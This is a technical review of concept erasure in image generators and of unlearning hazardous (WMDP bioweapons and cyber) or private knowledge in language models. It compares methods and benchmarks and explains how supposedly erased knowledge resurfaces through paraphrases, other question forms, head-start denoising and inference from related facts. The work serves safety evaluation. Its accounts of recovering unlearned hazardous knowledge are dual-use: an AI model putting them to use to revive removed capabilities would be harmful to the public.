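Amara and colleagues erased a target alone, with its paraphrases, or with unrelated concepts, and scored the resulting pictures for freedom from visible artefacts. The average score was 71.9 for the target alone, 78.3 with paraphrases, and 71.4 with unrelated concepts. Erasing a well-chosen group of inside neighbours may thus make an edit cleaner as well as more complete. They also tried adding outside neighbours to the retain set. Protecting tigers and panthers while erasing "cat" restored some of the lost quality, but cats gradually returned as the set grew.

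### Attributes that move to another object

Erasure can also distort an object without removing it. Saha and colleagues wrote prompts that named two objects and gave an attribute only to the erased one, such as "a wooden bench and a bird". After "bench" was erased, the model drew a wooden bird.

They call this attribute leakage. Even before any edit, the model attaches the attribute to the wrong object in 35% of pictures. After the edit, the rate is between 52% for UCE and 61% for SPM. Attributes of size leak most. Attention maps, which show the parts of a picture that each word influences, suggest that when the bench is erased, "wooden" acts on the bird instead.

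An ordinary neighbour test would count this as a success because the bench is gone and the bird is present. Leakage shows up only when the prompt combines the target with another concept and the detector checks the properties of what remains.

### Thorough erasure and few side effects

The results for Receler and UCE on artists suggest that a developer must choose between removing a concept completely and sparing its neighbours. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) argue that this trade-off reflects two ways an edit can work. In what they call avoidance, the edit redirects the prompt's guidance but leaves the model's knowledge of the concept in place. In destruction, the edit makes the model unlikely to produce pictures of the concept however it is guided, and they expect this to affect more nearby concepts.

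They tested seven methods on ten objects and three art styles. Two of their probes optimise the input until it revives the concept, which ordinary users would not do, but the others don't. In one of the others, the unedited model carries out the first 5 of 50 denoising steps, and the edited model finishes the picture. If the edited model can still draw the concept, those five steps should be enough to make it do so.

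| Method | Target recognised, plain prompt | Target recognised, after the head start | Unrelated concepts recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 42.7% | 75.0% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 36.5% | 71.7% |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 3.6% | 37.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD, full network | 1.0% | 32.5% | 70.4% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 2.4% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 52.2% |

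On plain prompts, all seven methods look nearly perfect. With the head start, four still draw the target in a third or more of the pictures, while three almost never do. These three also do worst on unrelated concepts. They are gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the target's pictures less likely; Task Vector, which trains a copy to produce more of them and then shifts the original model's weights the opposite way; and STEREO, which adds an adversarial search for prompts.

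Lu and colleagues also made some of the edits progressively stronger. With gradient ascent and Task Vector, the images for the target kept moving further from the originals, but with ESD they levelled off near what the model generates without a prompt. Beyond some point, strengthening an ESD edit therefore does little more to erase the target phrase, so any further damage to neighbours would come with almost no benefit. That would be Goodhart's law in its strong form, although the experiment did not track neighbours as the strength increased.

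This comparison shows a trade-off between removing the target and preserving other concepts, but not for every pair of methods. On EraseBench's objects, Receler and ESD preserve similar concepts about equally well, at 65.4% and 65.9%, yet Receler leaves the target in 8% of pictures and ESD in 25%. In the Van Gogh experiment, AdvUnlearn removes his style slightly more often than ESD and does less harm to other painters' styles. An inefficient enough method can therefore be improved on one measure without getting worse on the other. Because the seven methods differ in many respects, comparing them also cannot establish how much damage a given level of erasure requires. The test measured harm to unrelated concepts, so the evidence for expecting harm to nearby ones still comes mostly from EraseBench.

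### Newer generators

Most of this evidence comes from the first two generations of Stable Diffusion. Saha and colleagues repeated their main test on versions 1.5 and 2.1 with four of the methods, and the averages changed by about a point at most. This suggests that the results don't depend much on the version, but all of these models share the same basic architecture, so the results may not hold for other designs.

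Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use transformers and predict a velocity, the direction in which the unfinished picture should move, instead of noise. ESD's objective is still mathematically valid if velocities replace the noise predictions, but in practice the older methods adapt badly. On Stable Diffusion 3, Li and colleagues found the target absent from 31% of the unedited model's pictures and from 35% after UCE, so UCE did almost nothing. ESD raised the rate to 96% but reduced the caption score from 25.37 to 21.36. When it erased Van Gogh, his style disappeared completely and the caption score fell to 14.54. SalUn, which trains only the weights most relevant to the target, did much better, removing the target from 93% of pictures with a caption score of 25.82. But ConceptPrune also had a good caption score on the older model despite heavy losses among other painters, and the same could be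 true of SalUn.

In experiments on FLUX, erasure considerably damaged concepts that it should have kept. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) erased objects in groups of three. Averaged over ten groups, accuracy after ESD was 23% on the erased objects and 69% on the others. After EraseAnything, a method designed for these newer models, it was 21% and 55%. Results depended heavily on the group. When EraseAnything removed parachute, banana and Siamese cat, accuracy on the remaining objects was only 22%, compared with 78% for the paper's own method.

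Erasing celebrities comes closer to a real test of damage to neighbouring concepts, because the concepts to keep are other people's faces. Grebe and colleagues compared their method, GEM, with EraseFlow, previously the best method on FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3. Where the two methods differed most, EraseFlow retained 17% of the other celebrities on average and GEM retained 75%. This comparison was run by GEM's own developers, and GEM still lost a quarter of the celebrities it should have kept.

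## Unlearning hazardous or private knowledge in language models

Because a field of knowledge has no single name or sentence that an edit could target, developers who want a language model to forget part of virology, or everything about one person, collect a forget set of texts or question-answer pairs, and usually a retain set as well. Most methods minimise a sum of two terms, one for each set, and differ mainly in how they suppress the forget set.

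### Four ways to suppress a forget set

Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) the same probability before unlearning. Ordinary training raises the logarithm of this probability, and gradient ascent lowers it. Gradient difference, or GradDiff, lowers it on the forget set F and raises it on the retain set R:

L = (average of log π(y|x) over F) − λ·(average of log π(y|x) over R)

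The first term has no lower limit. Halving a probability from 50% to 25% reduces its logarithm by 0.69, and so does halving it from 0.002% to 0.001%. Training therefore keeps lowering the probability of responses that the model has already stopped giving. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this term tends to dominate the updates and that performance suffers despite the retain set.

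Negative preference optimisation (NPO) weakens the push as it succeeds. With r = π(y|x)/π₀(y|x), it minimises

L = (2/β)·(average of log(1 + r^β) over F)

Compared with gradient ascent, NPO multiplies each response's gradient by 2r^β/(1 + r^β), where r is the response's current probability divided by its original probability. For β = 1, the multiplier is 1 at the start, 0.18 when the probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value, and 0.02 when it has fallen to a hundredth. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026), a survey, credits NPO with slowing the collapse that gradient ascent causes. Researchers often add a retain term to NPO as well.

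Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) acts on the model's internal vectors. Let h be the vector for a token at a chosen layer and h₀ the original model's vector for the same token. The objective can be written as

L = (average of ‖h − c·u‖² over F) + α·(average of ‖h − h₀‖² over R)

where u is a fixed random direction and c sets the length of the vector to aim for, as *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes. All tokens of the forget text move towards the same meaningless point, while those of the retain text stay in place. Text in neither set moves according to its overlap with both, so the retain text has the same role as UCE's list of concepts to preserve.

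ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) trains the model to imitate one that lacks the knowledge. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024) derives the behaviour to imitate from the model's own ability to recognise the knowledge, and trains a low-rank update to produce it. One way to write this for a possible next word w is

P_target(w) ∝ P₀(w)·(P₀(novice | w) / P₀(expert | w))^η

where the ratio is the model's estimate of whether a text continuing with w comes from someone without or with the knowledge. Suppose the model gives a technical term 60% and a vague phrase 40%. It thinks the technical term points to an expert with 90% probability, while the vague phrase is uninformative. With η at 1, the two weights become 0.6 × 0.1/0.9 = 0.067 and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so the technical term falls to 14%. A harmless technical term would lose probability in the same way if the model associated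 it with the same experts.

A forget text about a dangerous pathogen also contains a lot of ordinary biology and English. *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) therefore gives each token in the forget set a weight between 0 and 1, and learns to lower it for tokens whose suppression conflicts with the retain set. The lower weights are meant to protect function words and punctuation. They would protect a harmless biological fact only if suppressing it also harmed performance on something in the retain set.

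### WMDP, TOFU, RWKU and MMLU

The usual test for hazardous knowledge is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which comes from the same paper as RMU, *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). It consists of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber security, including 1,273 on biological security. Each question has four options, so a model that has completely forgotten the material would score about 25%.

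Tests of unlearning private knowledge ask a model to forget facts about people. TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) has 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of the authors and then make it forget some, often 10%. Since the authors are invented, researchers can also train a comparison model that never saw the forgotten ones. TOFU only tests the removal of whole people. *FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) addresses this limitation with a dataset in which a model can be asked to forget an invented actor's phone number but keep the actor's career. RWKU uses 200 famous real people, whom the model knows from its original training.

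For everything that should remain, the standard measure is MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on general academic subjects. Li, Wang and colleagues report these accuracies for Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, with a retain term in every method:

| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64% | 45% | 58% |
| GradDiff | 27% | 28% | 43% |
| NPO | 27% | 30% | 44% |
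| RMU | 29% | 27% | 55% |

RMU lowers accuracy on both hazardous subjects to near chance and lowers the MMLU score by 3 points. By these measures it almost solves the problem, but the table includes no subjects between bioweapons and general education, so it doesn't show whether the model still understands vaccines.

MMLU scores can also fail to reflect severe damage to a model. The model's most probable option is counted as its answer, so it may score well without being able to write a sentence. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to remove ten famous people from a small Phi-3 model. MMLU accuracy fell only from 63.4% to 57.2%, but the model correctly answered at most 2% of the questions about other people, and its responses won 1% of comparisons with the original model's.

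### The ripple curve

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, fill the space between WMDP and MMLU with questions at graded distances from the target. They use "ripple effect" more broadly than RippleEdits does, for any unintended change to related knowledge, whether or not logic requires it. For a concept c, they define the knowledge-delta as

Δ(c) = U(original model, c) − U(unlearned model, c)

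where U is a measure of performance, here the share of multiple-choice questions answered correctly. The ripple effect at distance x from the target is the average loss over all concepts at that distance:

R(x) = average of Δ(c′) over concepts c′ with d(target, c′) = x

The result is a curve that, for hazardous knowledge, should start high and fall towards zero. Rinberg and colleagues deliberately do not specify its shape in between.

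The pipeline builds the test in four stages. First, a language model names the topic of each WMDP biology question. A search over the English Wikipedia then returns the 1,000 articles closest to that topic. Next, the language model extracts facts from each article and turns them into five multiple-choice questions. Finally, the original and unlearned models answer the questions, and the differences in their accuracy, grouped by distance, give the curve. Claude Sonnet 4 did all the extraction and writing. The 1,273 WMDP questions yielded 584 seed topics and 352,961 distinct questions.

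Distance can be measured by the cosine similarity of two articles' embeddings or by an article's rank in the search results. For an influenza virus, the first ten results are articles on other influenza viruses. Articles on herd immunity and DNA sequencing come between ranks 250 and 500, and lists of films come later.

Sixty-one human workers checked the stages in four experiments, giving 5,249 responses. Most WMDP topics are too specialised for them, so one version used only questions that a language model had classified as easy, and the other used 100 familiar topics such as photosynthesis.

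| Correct answers | Familiar topics | Easy WMDP-derived questions |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two topics is closer to a third? | 43.1% | 61.7% |
| Generated question, with the facts shown | 71.0% | 75.8% |
| Generated question, without the facts | 46.3% | 47.6% |
| Which topic is this article about? | 90.1% | 85.2% |
| Which topic is this question about? (majority vote) | 85.0% | 99.5% |

The low figures in the first row count "equally related" and "don't know" answers as failures. When one topic was in the first ten ranks and the other was far away, workers picked the closer one 85% to 97% of the time, but they did no better than chance when both were far away. The ranking therefore separates near topics from far ones, but small differences in rank mean little.

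### What the eight methods did

Rinberg and colleagues tested eight methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct, using models that an earlier study had released. GradDiff, RMU and ELM were among them, but NPO was not. The other five were:

- RMU+LAT, which adds adversarial training on internal vectors to RMU
- RepNoise, which makes the vectors for harmful inputs resemble noise
- Representation Rerouting (RR), which sends them in unrelated directions
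- TAR, which trains the model to resist later fine-tuning
- PB&J, which projects the concept's directions out of the vectors

Accuracy falls most near the target and generally recovers with distance, but the methods differ in how far the damage extends. ELM's curve recovers smoothly. GradDiff and TAR cause steep losses that persist at every distance, while RR and PB&J stay close to the original model on distant topics. Earlier reports on the same methods, which used MMLU, had found minimal loss. (Rohit Gandikota is an author of both ELM and RippleBench, which is worth knowing when ELM does well, although the released code and data allow others to repeat the test.)

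Some of the apparent damage to distant topics may come from how the benchmark counts questions. An article can be close to one seed topic and far from another, and its questions count at both distances, so each question appears nearly eight times on average. But the unlearning targeted the whole field at once. If a virus ranks 2nd for one seed topic and 700th for another, losing knowledge of it raises the damage curve at both points, even though the virus is near the target. Rinberg and colleagues mention that each article could be counted only at its smallest distance, which would avoid this problem, but they did not adopt that method.

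Rinberg and colleagues also tested ELM on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and a compressed Yi-34B, and found curves nearly identical to those for Llama. They conclude that the curve is a property of the method. The evidence for this is good for ELM, which they tested on four models, but thinner for RMU, which they tested only on Llama and Zephyr. They tested the other six methods only on Llama.

The released models include eight checkpoints per method, taken at successive stages of unlearning. RMU's accuracy declines steadily, while ELM's and GradDiff's drop sharply and then partly recover. Stopping RMU late therefore causes more damage, and stopping ELM early may leave the model at its lowest accuracy. Whether RMU is a case of strong Goodhart depends on whether its later checkpoints still remove any hazardous knowledge. ELM's recovery is also ambiguous, because the model could be regaining hazardous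 knowledge or harmless knowledge, such as that about vaccines. A curve of accuracy against distance from a seed topic cannot distinguish the two, because vaccines and hazards can be equally close to the topic.

### Were only the exact questions unlearned?

The unlearned models do much better on RippleBench questions about the nearest topics than on WMDP. Rinberg and colleagues call this the "bomb-next-door" gap and conclude that a model may have unlearned only "the exact items used during training".

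That wording is probably wrong about the training. RMU's objective changes the vectors a model computes for a text, and it does not use an answer key. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes RMU as using forget and retain datasets, and uses the 1,273 WMDP biology questions as a test set. ELM also targets a domain of knowledge. Rinberg and colleagues' own summaries of the methods mention data to be forgotten, harmful inputs and a target domain, but not training on the questions. If the questions served only as a test, the low WMDP scores already show some generalisation from the forget texts to questions about them.

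The gap would still need an explanation, and one possibility is that the two benchmarks test different kinds of knowledge. WMDP questions test specialised knowledge that could help someone cause harm. RippleBench questions test whatever facts Claude took from an encyclopaedia article, which could include the year someone discovered a microbe or the family it belongs to. Many of these facts are outside neighbours, even when the article is about the seed topic. A method that removed the hazardous details and kept the history would be working as intended, and it would produce this gap.

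Guessing also affects scores differently on RippleBench and WMDP. In RippleBench, the correct answer is C in 44.1% of questions, B in 37.6%, A in 10.2% and D in 8.1%. A model with no knowledge would score 44% by always answering C and 8% by always answering D. Rinberg and colleagues say that this imbalance does not affect their comparisons, because the original and unlearned models see the same questions. That holds only if unlearning does not change the model's preference among the letters. The imbalance also makes an accuracy of 40% on RippleBench hard to compare with 40% on WMDP.

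The RippleBench questions may also be easier. Without the facts, human workers answered "don't know" about a quarter of the time. When they chose an answer, they were right 61% to 65% of the time, so either they knew a good deal or the wrong options were easy to eliminate. However, these were the easier questions, so the rate for the full benchmark is probably lower.

Ambiguous words make some unrelated articles count as neighbours. One seed topic is a herbicide used in war, and its closest article by rank is about a music album of the same name, which unlearning toxicology should not affect. Rinberg and colleagues recognise this as a partial cause of the gap. They also find the gap substantially smaller when they measure distance by cosine similarity instead of rank, since a tiny difference in similarity can move an article by a full rank.

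They argue that the human study rules out a benchmark artefact because question quality did not change with distance. But this only compares RippleBench questions with one another. An artefact could just as well come from differences between RippleBench and WMDP questions, and the workers never answered both kinds under the same conditions.

The gap therefore shows that a WMDP score is a poor guide to a model's knowledge of neighbouring topics. But it doesn't show that unlearning suppresses particular wordings, because testing that requires asking for the same fact in different words, as several other experiments have done.

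### Probability that moves to rephrasings

Lowering the probability of one response raises the probability of others, because the probabilities add up to 1. Li, Wang and colleagues argue that much of the lost probability goes to rephrasings of the response, and call this the squeezing effect.

A language model gives each candidate a score and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. If gradient ascent acts directly on the scores, one step of size 1 lowers the target's score by 1 − p, where p is the target's current probability, and raises every other candidate's score by that candidate's own probability. The most likely alternative therefore gains the most, and in a well-trained model that alternative is usually a paraphrase of the target.

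As an invented example, suppose a model has three possible answers:

| Step | Target sentence | Rephrasing | Unrelated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| 2 | 23% | 64% | 13% |
| 3 | 7% | 83% | 10% |

After three steps, the model almost never produces the target sentence, but it still gives the unwanted content 90% of the time. In a real model, the rephrasing also shares weights with the target, so the same update may make the rephrasing less likely too. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

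Li, Wang and colleagues tested unlearning on TOFU, using a Llama model with 1 billion parameters that had to forget 10% of the benchmark's fictitious authors. They sampled responses from the original model, grouped them by probability and tracked each group during unlearning. The most likely responses, which were also closest in meaning to the targets, at first became more probable under both gradient ascent and NPO. This effect faded under gradient ascent, which eventually wrecked the model, but persisted under NPO.

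In one of their examples, the model originally said that the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience. After NPO it answered, "She mainly writes in English." The automatic scores suggest successful forgetting:

| Score | Before | After NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the original answer | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L (words shared with it, in order) | 1.00 | 0.20 |
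| Truth ratio, inverted so that lower means more forgetting | 0.63 | 0.34 |

English is an easy guess, though, so a model that had never read about this author might give the same answer. A better test compares NPO's answers with those of the model that never saw the forgotten authors. NPO's were considerably closer in meaning to the originals, as rated by another language model, so guessing cannot explain all of the similarity.

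A model can also do well on the same scores by collapsing. After gradient ascent, the model answered a question about another author's parents by repeating "always", and scored 0.00 on all three.

As a remedy, Li, Wang and colleagues add the model's own most confident answers to the forget set. With the 1-billion-parameter model, this raises TOFU's combined score for forgetting and usefulness from 0.58 with NPO to 0.61, while the model trained without the authors to be forgotten scores 0.64. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the score rises only from 0.63 to 0.64. The remedy covers the rephrasings that are currently most likely under the model, which may not include every inside neighbour.

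### The same fact in another form

*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) changes the form of the question rather than the wording of the answer. Its benchmark, ORT, asks about 200 famous people in four ways: a plain question, a sentence with a blank, a multiple-choice question, and a question to answer letter by letter. The fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice questions test the same facts as each other, as do the plain and letter-by-letter questions.

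Besides gradient ascent and NPO, which they trained on running text, they tested two methods that learn from question-answer pairs. Rejection tuning teaches the model to answer "I don't know", and direct preference optimisation (DPO) teaches it to prefer a refusal to the original answer. These are the relative falls in the probability of the correct answer in Llama3-8B-Instruct:

| Method and questions | Plain question | Blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
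|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, people to forget | 42% | 49% | 20% | 15% |
| NPO, people to forget | 47% | 53% | 20% | 17% |
| Rejection tuning, people to forget | 58% | 34% | 6% | 19% |
| DPO, people to forget | 49% | 27% | 4% | 12% |
| Gradient ascent, knowledge to keep | 8% | 21% | 8% | 4% |
| NPO, knowledge to keep | 6% | 21% | 7% | 5% |
| Rejection tuning, knowledge to keep | 48% | 29% | 5% | 14% |
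| DPO, knowledge to keep | 33% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

Rejection tuning gives the best result on plain questions but has almost no effect on multiple-choice ones. It also lowers by 48% the probability of correct answers to plain questions it should have left alone, because the model sometimes refuses those too. The model has evidently learned, in large part, to refuse a certain form of question, whoever the question is about. The edit therefore misses inside neighbours when they are tested in other forms and affects outside neighbours tested in the same form.

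The multiple-choice figures slightly understate the unlearning, because guessing limits how far they can fall. If each question has four options, the original probability of 71% can only drop to about 25%. Gradient ascent achieves 31% of that possible drop and rejection tuning 9%, both still well below their results on fill-in-the-blank questions.

The results are less clear-cut in Mistral-7B-Instruct, where NPO lowers the probability of spelled-out answers by 80% for the people to be forgotten, but also by 72% for the knowledge to be kept. Most of the apparent forgetting is therefore general damage to the model's ability to spell out answers.

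Unlearning sometimes extends to multiple-choice questions. GradDiff and NPO reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice questions to close to chance, but also lowered its MMLU score by 14 or 15 points. Training that damages the model this broadly may overcome the difference in form. If so, form dependence is partly a matter of how aggressively a developer applies unlearning.

Ye and colleagues' own method makes a rank-one edit, much like ROME's, so that the model processes the name "Stephen King" as though it were "Donald Trump". This avoids training on any form. In Llama, the edit reduces the four probabilities by 71%, 60%, 25% and 29%, while losses on knowledge meant to be kept are at most 8%. The effect still varies widely between forms. The method needs a name whose representation it can redirect, so it suits a person much better than a field such as virology.

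### Counting the worst answer

If a model reveals a supposedly forgotten fact in response to even one of ten phrasings of a question, it still retains the fact. Singh and colleagues therefore count a question as forgotten only if the model fails on every version of it. They ask each question in up to 15 paraphrases, then repeat each paraphrase after three unrelated questions with their answers, which encourage the model to answer. They use a language model to judge correctness because ROUGE-L agreed poorly with human judges.

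On LPF, the paper's own dataset of less prominent facts, the stricter count raised the score on the facts to forget by 31% for the original Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and by up to 43% for the unlearned models (both apparently in percentage points). On RWKU, with nine paraphrases, the increase was 17% for the original model and 6% to 28% for the unlearned ones. After rejection tuning, the Phi-3 model could still complete 89.1% of the blanks about forgotten people in at least one version, compared with 91.0% before.

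A worst-case count is fair only if correct guesses are rare. If a model without the knowledge had an independent 3% chance of guessing each of 30 versions of a question, it would get at least one right 60% of the time. With a yes-or-no question, of which TOFU has many, it would almost certainly get at least one right. LPF therefore uses questions whose answers are dates, names and places. It has 100 questions to forget and 500 to retain, all about five minor historical events.

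| Method | Facts to forget, worst case | Facts to keep, average | MMLU | Win rate against original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.0% | 60.1% | 59.6% | 0.50 |
| GradDiff | 2.0% | 46.8% | 57.5% | 0.22 |
| NPO | 6.0% | 44.8% | 57.6% | 0.27 |
| DPO | 32.0% | 54.3% | 58.5% | 0.42 |
| RMU | 12.0% | 59.1% | 49.6% | 0.37 |
| JensUn | 0.0% | 56.0% | 57.7% | 0.48 |

After unlearning with NPO, a model's score drops 15 points on the neighbouring facts it should keep but only 2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so MMLU misses most of the damage to neighbouring knowledge. With RMU, the score drops 1 point on those facts and 10 on MMLU, so a test of neighbouring facts cannot replace a general one either.

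JensUn, a method from Singh and colleagues, trains the model to answer "No idea". It measures the distance between the model's output and that answer with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has an upper limit and produces small gradients early in training. When the refusal has a probability of 0.1%, the gradient is about 0.007, compared with 2 for the more common Kullback–Leibler divergence. The small gradients allow time for training to balance forgetting against performance on the retain set. On related questions that the model should still answer, only 4.2% of 4,000 responses were refusals or nonsense.

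These results come from training on five paraphrases of each question and testing on others, so they show that unlearning can generalise across wordings when the training includes several. JensUn removes entire people less completely than single facts. When it was used to remove ten famous people from Phi-3, the worst-case accuracy afterwards was 6.1% on questions and 16.3% on fill-in-the-blank prompts. With 20 people and the same settings, these rates rose to 16.9% and 20.4%.

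### Damage that may be unavoidable

Even a perfect method may need to have some ripple effect. According to Rinberg and colleagues' summary of *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, by Barez and colleagues, a model that has lost a hazardous capability may be able to rebuild it from fragments of benign knowledge. Permanently removing the capability would then mean removing some of those fragments too.

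Suppose a harmful procedure consists of four steps, each a standard laboratory technique with legitimate uses. A model that knows all four and can reason well enough to combine them can work out the procedure, even if it retains nothing from any text describing the whole. The developer can remove one of the steps, which damages the model's knowledge of legitimate laboratory work, or leave them all and accept the risk. More precise editing does not remove this choice, because the harmful procedure and the legitimate work use the same techniques.

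The argument justifies only some of the damage that RippleBench measured, namely the loss of knowledge that the hazardous capability needs. It does not justify suppressing two researchers' names together because they often appear in the same texts, which is Rinberg and colleagues' example of an incidental ripple. It also does not justify the losses that GradDiff and TAR cause at every distance, including on topics unrelated to biology. A ripple curve does not show which damage is necessary and which is incidental. Before a method is chosen, someone with expertise in the field has to decide which neighbouring facts contribute to the hazard.

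## How to build and read a held-out test of neighbouring concepts

A tester should decide which concepts count as part of the target before the edit. If the target is "car", it is too easy after seeing the results to decide that a taxi isn't really a car because "taxi" survived, or that a bus is close enough to count as one because "bus" was erased.

### Writing down the boundary

A usable boundary for "car" is half a page of rules with examples. Taxis, hatchbacks and racing cars are inside, while buses and trucks are outside. Toy cars and pickup trucks are borderline, so the tester either assigns them to one side or lists them separately and leaves them out of both scores. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the inconsistency in how researchers evaluate unlearning to ambiguity about what a model should forget.

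WMDP's retained questions, for example, include the virology questions from MMLU. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position* that a model scores close to chance on them after RMU. Accuracy falls from 52.4% to 25.9%, while accuracy on college biology falls only 5 points. The virology loss counts as damage under the benchmark's rules, but a biosecurity specialist might call part of it success. RWKU has a similar problem. It assumes that the facts to forget about a celebrity don't overlap with the neighbouring facts to keep, and its baseline methods fail to do well on both at once.

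### Choosing inside and outside neighbours

For a language model, the inside neighbours include synonyms, subtypes and combinations with attributes, as well as other question forms and other languages, since unlearning in one language doesn't reliably carry over to the rest. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) tests the removal of 18 concepts, such as Harry Potter and World War II. It finds that models answer far fewer questions about the erased concept correctly in open-ended form than in multiple choice, even when the methods were tuned on multiple choice. Guessing explains some of the difference, but a test with only open-ended questions would still miss knowledge that multiple-choice questions reveal.

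Facts also have neighbours that follow from them by reasoning. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that edited models do worse as a question requires more intermediate steps, so a test should include questions with different numbers of steps. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) finds that after erasure, a model can use related facts to infer a fact that seems to be gone, even when it holds those related facts with low confidence. For example, a model meant to forget where Anna works may still know that she shares an office with Ben, and where Ben works. It could then infer Anna's employer, so a direct question about her employer is not enough to test whether the fact is gone.

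Outside neighbours of "car" should include siblings (bus, truck), look-alikes (a golf cart) and things people often mention with cars (a petrol station, a traffic light). A few distant concepts, such as forks and giraffes, help detect general damage.

Some test prompts should combine a concept to forget with one to keep. Thaker and colleagues joined two TOFU questions into one prompt, one about an author to forget and one about an author to keep. A model that had never seen the author to forget invented an answer about him and answered the other question correctly. A model trained to prefer refusals refused the whole prompt. In one example, ECO, a method that first classifies each prompt as one to forget or keep, answered both questions correctly, including the one it should have failed. Thaker and colleagues also replaced one wrong option in ordinary MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2". The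 unedited model's accuracy generally rose, because one wrong option was easier to rule out, but the RMU-edited model's accuracy fell by about 28%.

### Measuring distance

Sorting the neighbours by distance shows how far suppression and damage extend. There are four common measures, and each can mislead:

| Measure | What it uses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | The angle between the vectors of two names or texts | A synonym and a sibling can be equally close |
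| Retrieval rank | An article's place in a list of search results | The same rank means different things in different subjects |
| Position in a hierarchy | Steps up and down a tree of categories | It separates look-alikes and things that occur together |
| Links in a knowledge graph | Relations between two entities | A link doesn't show whether the other fact should change |

The same rank can indicate different degrees of relatedness, depending on how many articles there are on a subject. Rinberg and colleagues note that the article ranked 400th for influenza may still be closely related to it, while for the Hadza people of Tanzania the results may be off topic by rank 50. For the 2001 anthrax attacks, an article about a data leak at a genetic testing company ranks seventh. Cosine similarity avoids this problem because it has an absolute scale, but both measures use the same embeddings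 and are affected by Wikipedia's uneven, Western-centred coverage.

A hierarchy shows most clearly which concepts are part of the target concept, which is why SEE uses one. But it predicts poorly where damage will occur, because related concepts can be in different branches, such as lock and key, one of EraseBench's pairs. *GrOCE* (2025), an erasure method for image generators, represents similarity, hierarchy and co-occurrence as separate relations. A test can do the same by labelling each neighbour with its relation to the target, rather than combining the relations into one distance.

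In a knowledge graph, the United States links directly to both its president and its capital. If an edit changes the president, the First Lady should also change, but the capital should not. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) uses logical rules to find the facts that must change, and selects others to preserve, such as the capital, currency and continent. The number of affected facts also varies between edits. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, moving Rome to France changes facts including the Colosseum's country and the language people speak in Rome. Testing a whole graph would take too long, so *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) tests only the facts most similar to the edit. This saves time but again has the weaknesses of selecting facts by similarity.

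Damage can also be asymmetric. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* erased objects from a set of 25, in five groups of related objects, and measured how well the edited models drew the others. The damage was strongest within the target's own group, but erasing object A could harm object B more than erasing B harmed A. Cosine similarity cannot predict this asymmetry because it is the same in both directions. The formula for a rank-one edit can, because its denominator depends only on the target, while its numerator stays the same when the target and the neighbour swap places.

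Another measure is the similarity between the model's gradients. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) compares the gradient for an edited fact with that for a related fact, and finds that the more similar they are, the better the edit carries over to the related fact. The paper reports only a correlation. Gradient similarity is useful for finding neighbours at risk, but it should not decide which ones count as inside the target concept, because the test's boundary would then depend on the model being tested.

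Whatever the measure, a few broad bands are enough. Human judges agreed with RippleBench's ranking only when the difference in rank was large.

### Separating tuning from testing

A developer needs three separate groups of neighbours: one for the forget and retain sets, one for choosing settings such as the number of training steps, and one for the final score. The developer has to split them by concept rather than by prompt. If "a yellow taxi" is in the tuning group and "a taxi at night" is in the final group, the final score gives little evidence about subtypes that the developer never thought of.

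Researchers often use a published benchmark for tuning. Yüce and colleagues choose their settings using RWKU's own scores on the facts to forget and the neighbouring facts to keep, then treat a language-model judge's verdicts as the main result. Switching to a different judge guards against overfitting to RWKU's scoring method, but the test also needs new neighbouring facts to guard against overfitting to the ones used for tuning.

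### Running the unedited model first

If the original model cannot draw a hatchback, the absence of hatchbacks after the edit doesn't show that the edit had any effect. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, therefore says a credible test should check that the target was present before the edit. Damage should also be measured against the original model's results rather than a perfect score, since even unedited GPT-J falls well short of 100% on CounterFact's neighbourhood score.

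It makes sense to report weak concepts, which the unedited model often fails to draw, separately from the rest, since they may reveal slight general damage that stronger concepts hide. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, the unedited model drew most objects almost every time, but succeeded with "oboe" and "bell cote" in only about 60% of images. Both got worse after every erasure, even of Taylor Swift or Van Gogh. In a test of erasing English springer spaniels, a drop in oboe accuracy would therefore indicate general fragility rather than closeness to dogs.

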